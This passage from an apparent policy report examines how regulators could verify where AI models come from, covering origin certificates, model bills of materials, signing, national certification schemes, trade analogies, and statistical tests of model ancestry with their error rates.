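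If a certificate is false, the regulator needs someone it can hold liable. In the worked chain that can only be Firm C, so it makes sense for the company selling in the covered market to sign for the whole chain and recover its losses from its suppliers by contract. Similarly, American customs law holds the importer responsible for the declaration and caps the penalty for fraud at the domestic value of the goods. But Lab A's weights are free, so the same cap could be close to zero. A rule for models would have to base the penalty on something else, such as Firm C's revenue from the app.

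### Bills of materials

A model bill of materials is a record of the base models, data, teacher models and firms that went into a model, and an origin certificate is only as reliable as this record. The idea comes from software. When a researcher reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, in late 2021, companies spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. A company with a list of components could have searched it instead. If someone found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, buyers could use model bills of materials to find which products descend from that model.

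Formats for such a record already exist. CycloneDX added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023, and SPDX, a rival standard that the Linux Foundation maintains, added them in 2024. Developers can use either format to name a model's ancestors, but neither requires them to.

The EU comes closer to requiring it. The code of practice that many large developers signed in 2025 includes a documentation form on which developers state whether their model modifies a general-purpose model already on the Union market. Lab A kept its model off that market, so Firm C could arguably write "not applicable".

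In the United States, a requirement is still only a proposal. According to Smalley, the House committees' November report makes 12 recommendations, including a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials. A more modest measure, H.R. 6461, cleared the House science committee in June 2026. According to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, it would set up a pilot programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary templates for documenting models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

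The White House is considering a cruder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials have discussed making companies like Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, to discourage that use without banning it. Such a notice would be an origin certificate that lists only the developer's country. It would work for Airbnb, which knows that it uses Qwen. It is less clear what a company should post if it runs an Nvidia model built on Qwen weights, and Firm C might not know it had anything to post because Firm B never told it about Lab A.

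A bill of materials can omit an important entry even if every entry it lists is accurate. Chang and colleagues therefore require official documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis before they call one model the descendant of another. A similar name, architecture or style of answer isn't enough. They also warn that two models may be related even if no relationship is disclosed, and they suggest that buyers combine a bill of materials with technical checks in proportion to the risk.

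### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing protects the link between a document and a set of weights. A program first computes a hash, a short string of characters, from the weights file. Changing one weight out of 2.8 trillion produces a completely different hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone who downloads the weights can recompute the hash and use the public key to check it against the one the developer signed. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its tools for signing models. Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue.

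If the algorithm is sound and nobody has stolen the key, a valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these files. It provides no evidence of who trained the model, what they trained it on or whether it is safe. Firm B could sign its renamed model with its own key, and the signature would pass every check.

Signatures are more useful when firms sign statements about what they did. Suppose Lab A publishes files with hash X. Firm B signs a statement that it turned X into Y, and Firm C signs one that it turned Y into Z. A regulator can follow these statements back to Lab A, and if a test certificate includes hash Z, nobody can reuse it for another model. But if Firm B falsely states that it trained Y from scratch, its signature will still be valid, and someone would have to compare the models themselves to detect the lie.

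Hashes are also too strict for some purposes. When a hosting company quantizes a model, the model's behaviour changes only slightly, but every file changes, so a certificate tied to the old hash no longer matches. The rule could let whoever converts the files sign a statement describing the conversion and repeat a short version of the tests.

### Who checks the signer

A developer can certify itself or pay somebody else to do it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common ways certification fails. Companies display the symbol without doing what it stands for, or they meet the requirements but the programme still misses its goal. The paper advises certifiers to emphasise governance criteria that stay useful as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and to update the technical criteria over time.

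The PIP breast implant scandal shows the danger of relying on governance alone. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received them before French regulators stopped the sales in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier did not have to make surprise visits or test the product unless it had evidence of a problem. French courts still found TÜV negligent later. An AI auditor who reviews a lab's safety procedures without testing its model could miss an equally serious fault.

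Only some jurisdictions are moving towards outside checks. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in AI regulation.

*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further, proposing a system based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training any model above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out the conditions for its use. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design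 reliable experiments for them.

It supports the comparison by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 on Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. The design also has no route for a company like Firm C, because it begins before training and Lab A had finished training before Firm C came along.

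### Passing duties along the chain

A law can require each company to document its direct suppliers and business customers, instead of asking one company to document the whole supply chain. EU food law has done this since 2005. A sausage maker must be able to name the firm that supplied its meat and the firms that bought its sausages, so inspectors can trace a contaminated batch from one company's records to the next.

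For models, Firm C would have to record that it got the weights from Firm B, with the date and the hash, and ask Firm B where it got them. A company that downloads weights without a contract could still record the repository and the exact version. These records cost very little to keep. But the chain of records stops at the first firm outside the covered market that refuses to answer, which here is probably Firm B.

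### Diamonds: genuine certificates for the wrong stones

The Kimberley Process is a worldwide system of origin certificates signed by governments. Since 2003, participating countries have agreed to let rough diamonds cross their borders only in sealed containers with an official certificate stating that the stones did not finance rebel wars. These countries may trade rough diamonds only with each other. The scheme covers more than 80 countries and nearly all production.

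Its supporters point out that conflict diamonds fell from perhaps 15 percent of trade in the 1990s to under 1 percent. However, many of those stones had come from the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, which both ended in 2002, before the scheme began. The scheme did affect some members. The Republic of Congo lost its membership in 2004 because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and it did not return until 2007.

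A dealer in a trading hub can combine parcels of diamonds from several countries, and the re-export certificate can then list their origin as mixed. Each government also runs its own controls between the mine and the border, and some governments have almost none. After the scheme suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, UN investigators estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 carats out of the country in roughly a year. Once a smuggled stone enters a neighbouring country's supply, that country can issue a genuine certificate for it.

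Merging models resembles mixing parcels, except that a developer knows which models it merged and can list them. The comparison with weak governments is more worrying, because if Firm B's government certified models on the word of local companies, the certificate would make Firm B's account look more reliable without improving it.

The scheme's definition was also too narrow. It covers stones that finance rebels, so it gave little basis for acting when Zimbabwe's army killed miners in the Marange diamond fields in 2008. Global Witness, a campaign group that helped create the scheme, left it in 2011. A certificate that covered only a model's country of origin would have the same fault, because a buyer could read it as a promise about safety.

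### Steel and cotton: what happens when the papers are missing

The EU's carbon border mechanism can make importers pay more when they lack verified emissions data. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have had to account for the emissions from making them. An importer can use the factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise it must use a default value, which the European Commission generally bases on average emissions in the exporting country plus a mark-up. For most goods, the mark-up is 10 percent for 2026, rising to 30 percent from 2028.

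The default includes a mark-up because a plain average would let the dirtiest producers gain by not reporting their emissions. Suppose three mills emit 1, 2 and 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the default is their average, 2. The two cleaner mills lose nothing by reporting, but the dirtiest will use the default and avoid the charge on a third of its emissions. Even with a 30 percent mark-up, the default is only 2.6, so that mill still gains by not reporting. The default must be at least as high as the worst producer's emissions to remove the incentive.

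There is little evidence yet on how well verification works, because importers don't file their first annual declarations until 2027. In the trial phase's first round of reports, in early 2024, only about a tenth of the companies that German and Swedish authorities expected to report did so, according to press accounts at the time.

American law on forced labour in China is stricter. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, the customs agency CBP presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involved forced labour. CBP bars the goods unless the importer provides "clear and convincing evidence" to the contrary. By mid-2025 it had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion and refused entry to over 10,000 of them.

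In the law's first two years, CBP reported no case in which an importer had overcome the presumption. Importers who got their goods released did so by showing that nothing in the shipment came from Xinjiang, so the law didn't apply. The presumption therefore mainly requires importers to document their supply chains. It has also encouraged companies to reshuffle their supplies. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported in 2023 that some solar companies had built separate supply chains, with Xinjiang-free panels for the United States and others for everyone else.

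### Declarations from carmakers

The US rule on connected cars relies on companies' own declarations. Carmakers and importers of the covered parts must file a declaration with the Commerce Department each year, at least 60 days before the first sale or import. The company certifies that it hasn't knowingly broken the ban on Chinese and Russian suppliers and that it has investigated its supply chain. "Knowingly" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. Violations can lead to fines and, if wilful, prison.

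The department originally proposed that each declaration include a full bill of materials for software and hardware. After industry objected, it let companies choose their own evidence, which they must keep for ten years and produce on request. This protects suppliers' secrets, but officials reading a declaration see very little of the evidence behind it. The ban is too new for there to be a useful record of how many declarations are accurate.

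Firm C could sign a declaration like this after asking Firm B for its sources and checking the answer. The wide definition of "knowingly" would matter more than any form, because if a company offers a capable model but has plainly never owned enough computers to train it, that is an obvious sign that someone else trained it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed certifying countries rather than firms. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

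Under this proposal, a certified country would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, the training of models above a compute threshold (10^24 FLOP, for example), and the firms that train them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a lab's secrets would stay with its own government. Members would also apply a rule of origin, requiring that any AI used to develop a product was trained in a certified country. Place of training is usually a poor guide to risk, but it makes sense here because the country hosting the computers would have licensed both the data centre and the training run.

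The main incentive is access to members' markets, and precedents suggest it can be strong. The FAA rates other countries' aviation regulators. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until 2023, when Mexico regained its rating after changing its law. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list". Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that a listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

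To discourage backsliding, Trager and colleagues also propose certifying a country only if its own law contains the import ban. Governments would then automatically punish a country that fails to comply, and would have to spend political effort to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the regime harder to start, and that the departure of a few large markets could unravel it.

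Their evidence that such regimes work is weaker. They cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite far more traffic, but aircraft also improved greatly in those 75 years. They report that 76 percent of countries complied with the money-laundering standards in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but note that compliance is easier to measure than money laundering itself.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) later presented the same proposal, again for civilian AI. Harack and Trager have since worked on how countries could verify each other's compliance.

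Leading countries might fail the standard. American frontier safety laws are state laws, and CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that two senators were still urging the administration in October to mandate federal standards and independent testing. China reviews AI services offered to the public before release, so it might do better than the United States on regulatory capacity. It might be hard to write a standard that excludes Chinese models and admits American ones without mentioning nationality.

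Developers could also move to the laxest certified country. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, this happened with spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to restrict its export, but some governments never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and vendors moved to where controls were weakest. *AI regulation*, an academic article on regulatory competition, adds that companies can share their gains from avoiding a rule with the places that host them, which gives those governments a reason to stay lax. Shipping, one of the models for the proposal, has had this problem for decades. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands own few ships but register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. Other countries respond by inspecting foreign ships in port. The equivalent for models would be to test the product as well as read its certificate.

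A club of certified countries also can't keep out every harm. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to a similar plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the grounds that a biological weapon designed with a model's help threatens members and non-members alike. This objection counts against a club meant to make the whole world safer, but much less against one meant to protect its members' own markets.

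### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, and many have no regulator who could supervise one. *When the framework doesn't fit*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Even in the EU, only 8 of 27 member states had named the single point of contact that the AI Act requires.

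Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies directly for any government that asked, while that government imposed the penalties. Small countries would then not have to pay for an agency. The United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* recommends instead that countries align their laws with international technical standards and recognise each other's core safety standards, so that small regulators would not have to design a system themselves.

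A country without a frontier developer still needs checking, because intermediaries can operate there. The licence for data centres would probably catch Lab A's long training run, but it might miss Firm B, which could do its work on 100 advanced chips in under seven weeks. Firm B's 4×10^23 FLOP is also below the example threshold for a training licence, so its country could meet all three requirements without noticing the work.

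*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that because AI systems remain hard to inspect, governance is shifting towards procedures such as certification, and that "swing states" between the United States and China can use this opacity to gain influence. One way would be to certify foreign models with little scrutiny. A safer rule would give a country with no frontier developer a provisional certificate, which would lapse unless the country kept a register of companies that modify or resell large models.

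### The papers Firm C could collect

Firm C has more leverage over Firm B than over Lab A, because Firm B could lose it as a customer. Firm C could demand the name of the base model, the hash of the files Firm B started from, a description of what Firm B changed, and the model's refusal rates before and after the changes. Firm B has an obvious reason to leave out the refusal rates, since they could show that its changes made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

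Firm C could easily find Lab A's public documents once it knew the name. They might include a description of the model, the licence and the hashes of the published files. Lab A has little reason to provide more, because helping a company in a market that its licence excludes would weaken its claim to have stayed out of that market.

| Certificate | From Lab A | From Firm B | From Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
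| Origin | Public description, licence and file hashes | A signed statement naming Lab A, if Firm B is willing | A full record of its own training |
| Test | Perhaps results for the original model, which Firm B then changed | Perhaps its own results | Independent tests of the finished model |
| Regime | None | None | Confirmation from the regulator, for its own training only |

Firm C can therefore at best provide a chain of signed statements that correctly shows an uncovered producer at the start, plus good tests of the finished model. However diligent it is, it cannot get a regime certificate for Lab A, because Lab A was never under the duties. A rule requiring one would be a ban, and a government that wants that should say so openly in the rule.

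### A presumption against undocumented models

Requiring an origin certificate without penalizing missing information puts honest sellers at a disadvantage. If Firm C admits that its app descends from Lab A's model, it has to pay for tests and repairs. If it says it doesn't know, and the regulator can't prove the connection, it pays nothing. The carbon and forced-labour schemes address this problem by making ignorance cost the seller at least as much as the worst truthful answer. For AI, a regulator would treat any model of unknown ancestry as though a non-covered producer had trained it, until the seller showed otherwise.

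The seller should be able to escape the presumption by testing the model as well as by producing records. The forced-labour law has to depend on documents because a customs officer can't tell from a cotton shirt whether the workers who made it were free. Firm C, however, can test its own model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The presumption would then require only that somebody fully evaluate an undocumented model before it is sold.

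The burden on open-source developers depends on who has to prove compliance. If everyone who publishes a model had to, a student who merged two models for fun would need a compliance file. If only companies that sell in the covered market had to, the student would not need one, but those companies might stop using the student's work and favour models from Alibaba, Nvidia and other large developers with staff to write documentation. Independent developers could then lose commercial users without having broken any rule.

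Weixin Liang and colleagues studied about 75,000 models on the repository Hugging Face in 2023 and found that fewer than half had any documentation. Those models accounted for around 90 percent of downloads, so most use would start from a model with at least some record. But developers often left the sections on limitations and evaluation blank, and a page of description is much less complete than a bill of materials.

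A small developer who fine-tunes a Qwen model can name the parent model in one line. But the developer can't document what Alibaba hasn't published about its own training data and teacher models. Every model derived from Qwen has the same gap, and Alibaba counts more than 100,000 of them. Since one evaluation of a shared base model can serve every model built on it, a regulator could keep a public register of base models that a competent evaluator has tested, indexed by hash. A developer could then cite the entry and document only its own changes.

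A size limit would exempt most hobby projects. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so a model with 7 billion active weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6×10^23 FLOP. With 100 billion active weights, the same training would need 9×10^24 FLOP, still just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The regulator could apply the presumption only to models with more than 100 billion active weights. Anyone can read a model's size from its published files, even when the developer has disclosed nothing else. Lab A's model would probably be several times larger than the limit. The limit would miss a small model distilled from a dangerous larger one, so the regulator would need the power to require testing of a smaller model when it had a specific reason to worry.

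## Testing whether a declared ancestry is true

An inspector who doubts Firm B's signed statement about its model's ancestry has to compare the model with its possible parents. The strongest tests need both models' weights, but others need only their answers. In the worked chain, the inspector could probably get the weights, because Lab A has published its model's weights and Firm C operates in the covered market, where a regulator can demand a copy.

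### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated starting points, even if their developers used the same design and data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test whether two models were trained independently.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which respond to different patterns in the text. Their order within a layer is an accident of the random start. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them, so unit 7 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 7 in its parent. If the two models had separate starts, unit 7 in one is no more like unit 7 in the other than like any other unit. The test works as follows:

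1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in the first is to every unit in the second.
2. Pair off the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
4. Calculate how often two independent models would match that well by chance (the p-value), and combine the results from all the layers.

For a layer with n units, the third step uses a rank correlation:

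r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has four units. If each pairs with the unit in the same position, every d is 0 and r is 1. If units 1 to 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared distances add up to 10 and r is 0. Four units paired at random would line up perfectly about once in 24 tries, but thousands of units practically never would.

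Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no link between them.

The signal survives a lot of further training. One of the 69 pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on an additional 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's original training. Firm C added 40 percent to Lab A's compute, so the test would probably still link their models.

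The inspector would then know that the models share an ancestor, but not which came first. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) report the same limit in their weight test, which gives the same score whichever model the inspector treats as the parent. The date Lab A published its files would usually settle the question. If it didn't, both models might descend from a third, perhaps one made by a covered producer.

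### What survives fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Some older fingerprints (measurements that characterise a model) are less durable than Zhu and colleagues' test. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that after continued training, several of them largely reflected similarities in the models' training data rather than which model descended from which. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based measures dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models, while a newer measure stayed close to its maximum.

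Quantizing a model does little to hide its ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a Mistral model with a version of it stored at about four bits per weight and got a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is about 15 gigabytes, so a regulator could screen many models.

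Merging weakens the evidence of a model's ancestry but does not remove it. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so an inspector who has samples from every parent can solve for the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on a model whose maker had published its recipe as 36, 34 and 30 percent of three parents, and recovered 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. But their tool did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were almost identical and the merging method had added noise. The calculation also needs a list of candidate parents, and if the list is wrong, the result can attribute a large share of the model to a grandparent.

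These tests cannot detect distillation, because the student model starts from its own random weights. Thakur and Khoury's test classifies distilled students as unrelated to their teachers, which is correct under a rule that defines origin by weights. But an inspector cannot use such a test to check whether a developer has named all its teacher models.

Developers can also disguise a model by changing its stored weights in ways that leave its answers unaltered but defeat the basic test. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version of the test that withstood the disguises they tried, but its p-values have no mathematical guarantee. Bin Adil and Aamir state that their tool does not cover someone who retrains a model on a large scale. A match is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result. Unrelated models almost never match by accident on a well-designed test, but a clean result could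 mean that the models are unrelated or that one is well disguised.

### Comparing answers

If a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights on a server abroad, an inspector may have only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this case in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*.

The inspector sends a few thousand short random prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and several control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the suspect. The inspector leaves out prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". For each prompt, the inspector records only the first token of each model's answer, then calculates how often the suspect's token matches the parent's and each control's.

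The test reports a link only if the suspect model agrees with its suspected parent more often than with any control, by a statistically significant margin. This requirement gets stricter as the number of controls grows. Suppose that out of 3,000 prompts the suspect agrees with Lab A's model on 60 percent and with the closest control on 45 percent. Chance would explain a one-point gap but not a 15-point one, so the test reports a link.

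Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. These models had at most 4 billion weights, so the error rates may differ for a model the size of Lab A's.

Adding prompts did not always help, because a larger sample also picks up slight similarities that have other causes, such as similar training data. As the number of prompts rose, the share of reported links that were real fell. The choice of controls mattered even more. In the more varied of the two benchmarks, which included medical and coding models, fewer than 10 percent of reported links were correct when the test used only four randomly chosen controls. Two medical models can agree often because of their shared medical knowledge, so an inspector needs other medical models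 for comparison.

Some simpler tests are unreliable. One compares the token counts that hosted services often report for a customer's text, since related models might be expected to count alike. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, set a threshold that correctly separated all 12 known pairs, then applied it unchanged to 12 new pairs. Six of these gave too little usable data, often because the service limited requests or left out the count. Among the other six, the test recognised only two of the four pairs from the same family. Chen recommends fixing the threshold before the real test and allowing a verdict of "uninformative", so that missing data does not count as a difference. A regulator should do the same, or a firm could look independent by blocking the inspector's requests.

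A model's answers can also show whether a reseller runs the model it advertises. Certificates need such a test because a buyer of a hosted service cannot check the hash of weights on someone else's server. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks for numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that its designers set up to be profitable for a cheating reseller, and it raised no false alarms. In audits of real resellers, 7 of 28 services gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. A country that certified hosting companies without testing their claims would miss cases like these.

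### Nvidia's Nemotron models and their Qwen ancestors

The August 2026 study by Cisco and VAIL found that Nemotron models still resemble Qwen after Nvidia's retraining. Chang and colleagues tested whether two kinds of fingerprint agreed with Nvidia's documentation, which records which models it built on Qwen weights, on Meta's Llama weights and on its own weights.

Cisco's fingerprint combines five measurements of a model's weights, including the geometry of its word representations and how the size of its weights varies from layer to layer. VAIL fingerprints a model's behaviour by running the model on a fixed input and building a simplified mathematical description of how it turns that input into predictions. VAIL then compares the descriptions of different models.

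For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours, meaning the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue of 184 or the 100 most similar in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. If ancestry left no trace, the Qwen share of these neighbours should have been close to the base rate, which is the Qwen share of the whole catalogue.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Cisco: models tested | Cisco: Qwen share of neighbours | VAIL: models tested | VAIL: Qwen share of neighbours |
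|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9 percent | 27 | 28.1 percent |
| Nvidia's own | 9 | 11.9 percent | 10 | 20.4 percent |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0 percent | 9 | 3.9 percent |
| Base rate | | 12.0 percent | | 14.9 percent |

Qwen-based Nemotron models had Qwen neighbours at 1.74 times the base rate in Cisco's catalogue (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 times in VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). For all Nemotron models together, the ratio was 1.27 in Cisco's catalogue and 1.46 in VAIL's, and Cisco's interval of 0.99 to 1.56 just includes 1, the value for no effect. In VAIL's catalogue, Google's models had Qwen neighbours at the base rate, and Meta's had far fewer.

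Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. To test whether this was luck, the researchers reshuffled the results among the groups 100,000 times. Judging by the reported p-values, reshuffling produced an ordering as strong as the real one once in VAIL's data and never in Cisco's.

Chang and colleagues describe this as evidence consistent with the documented ancestry, not proof of it. Two models can resemble each other because they share training data, a teacher model, a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or a design. For example, Nvidia's own-weight models had Qwen neighbours at the base rate when compared by weights, but above it when compared by behaviour, perhaps because Nvidia trained some of them on text that Qwen models wrote. The researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the catalogues. They also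 relied on Nvidia's documents to group the models, so they showed that the fingerprints agree with honest records, not that they would expose a false one.

Individual models also vary widely around the averages. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours, while a model built on Nvidia's own weights had 38. An inspector who judged a single model by this measure would often be wrong. The study has other limits. Several of the models are close variants of one another, and the two companies, which both have a commercial interest in such tests, chose what went into their catalogues.

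### A score needs a comparison

In January 2026 the head of the Korean company Sionic AI accused a rival, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from one by Zhipu. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models trained from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accusation relied on a 96.8 percent similarity in parts of the LayerNorm weights, a small set that rescales the signals passing through the model.

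These weights tend to be positive numbers of similar size in any model, so their cosine similarity, the usual measure, is always high. If one model has the weights 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 and another has 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, their similarity is 0.99. Subtracting the average of 1 from each weight leaves only the differences, and the similarity falls to −0.5. In a later re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI accepted that a figure like 0.99 means nothing until it is compared with the figures for other pairs of models.

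Upstage answered the accusation within a day. Digital Today reports that Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, and streamed the session on YouTube. The accuser apologised the next day.

A similar dispute in 2025 was never clearly resolved. An anonymous group claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the key correlation was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models, which is stronger evidence than that offered against Upstage. Huawei denied the claim, the group's published analysis disappeared, and no neutral party was able to rerun it.

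Bin Adil and Aamir concluded that a false accusation is the worst mistake a tool for testing model ancestry can make. Their tool reports every score beside the scores of pairs of unrelated models, and it gives no verdict when the evidence is only suggestive.

### How many flags are right

Cisco tested its kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and got four wrong. It attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the kit's F1 score, which combines missed matches with false ones, as 0.963. With four errors, that score implies that the kit found 52 of the 55 related pairs (about 95 percent) and wrongly matched one of the 56 unrelated pairs (about 2 percent).

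Suppose a regulator runs a test with those error rates on 1,000 models to find descendants of Lab A's model. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many descendants there are:

| Descendants among the 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98 percent |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84 percent |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32 percent |

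The test is equally accurate in every row. When descendants are rare, most flags are wrong, because the 2 percent of non-descendants flagged by mistake outnumber the 95 percent of descendants flagged correctly. An inspector can make a flag more likely to be correct by testing only models that already look suspicious, as Composer 2 did after users noticed references to Kimi.

False matches are more likely when the inspector does not know which parent to look for and has to check many candidates. Cisco's kit can compare a model with a database of about 150 base models. If each comparison had an independent 2 percent chance of a false match, about 95 percent of unrelated models would match at least one of the 150. The true figure should be much lower, because Cisco chose hard cases for its benchmark and most models in a database look nothing like the one being tested. Still, the error rate for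 one pair is a poor guide to the error rate of a search through a whole database. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for such searches that returns a set of possible ancestors and limits the chance of a false attribution to a level chosen in advance.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found the right parent for all 13 descendants they tested and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.8 percent.

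Exact tests on weights, by contrast, let the regulator choose the false-match rate. At a threshold of one in a million, checking 990 unrelated models against 150 base models would produce about 0.15 false matches on average. That guarantee depends on assumptions about how the base model was trained, which hold for most modern models, but it does not require the inspector to trust the developer of the suspect model.

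### What a flag should trigger

If only 32 percent of flags are right, a flag does not meet even the ordinary civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". At 84 percent it does, but a regulator who refused models because of a flag alone would wrongly refuse about one in six of those flagged. Regulators should therefore treat a score from a fingerprint or from a model's answers as grounds for opening an inquiry, but never as enough to decide it.

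An honest firm can answer an inquiry fairly easily. A company that trained its own model should have logs and checkpoints from the training run, as Upstage did, and these are much harder to fake than a signed statement. If a company has no such records, the inspector has a second reason to doubt its claim. Asking for records is better than running another fingerprint test, because the same shared training data might distort both tests.

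An exact match on weights should count for more. If the match is far beyond chance and the suspected parent was published first, a regulator can reasonably reject the declaration unless the firm rebuts the evidence. The regulator could then apply the presumption for undocumented models instead of banning the model. Fining the firm for a false declaration should require further evidence, such as documents showing that it knew the truth. In the worked chain, Firm C may have believed Firm B's lie and passed it on.

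In January 2026, the South Korean project that had cleared Upstage disqualified Naver Cloud because of its model's origin. Lee (2026), in *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?*, reports that the component Naver's model used to process images was 99.51 percent similar to Alibaba's, and that Naver admitted using Alibaba's. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry found the evidence in Naver's technical report, which mentioned the component. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) adds that ten outside experts reviewed the teams' reports and training logs.

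The ministry had good evidence, but its procedure was weaker. Naver sent an explanation after the evaluation had begun, and the ministry did not consider it. The ministry also disqualified a company for failing the "from scratch" requirement before promising more detailed guidelines on what the term means. Teams had ten days to object, but Naver accepted the decision.

Losing a market is more serious than losing a place in a government contest, so a safety regime should give firms more protection than a contest does. A flagged firm should receive the test's name and version, the threshold, its score, the suspected parent and the scores of unrelated models, so that its own experts can rerun the test. It should have perhaps 30 days to respond, and the regulator should have to consider anything it receives in that time. Reviewers who did not run the original test should decide the appeal, and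 they should keep training logs confidential, since few firms will want to publish theirs. The firm should be able to keep selling the model until the reviewers decide, unless tests of the model's behaviour show a danger.

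## Where the rule can be enforced

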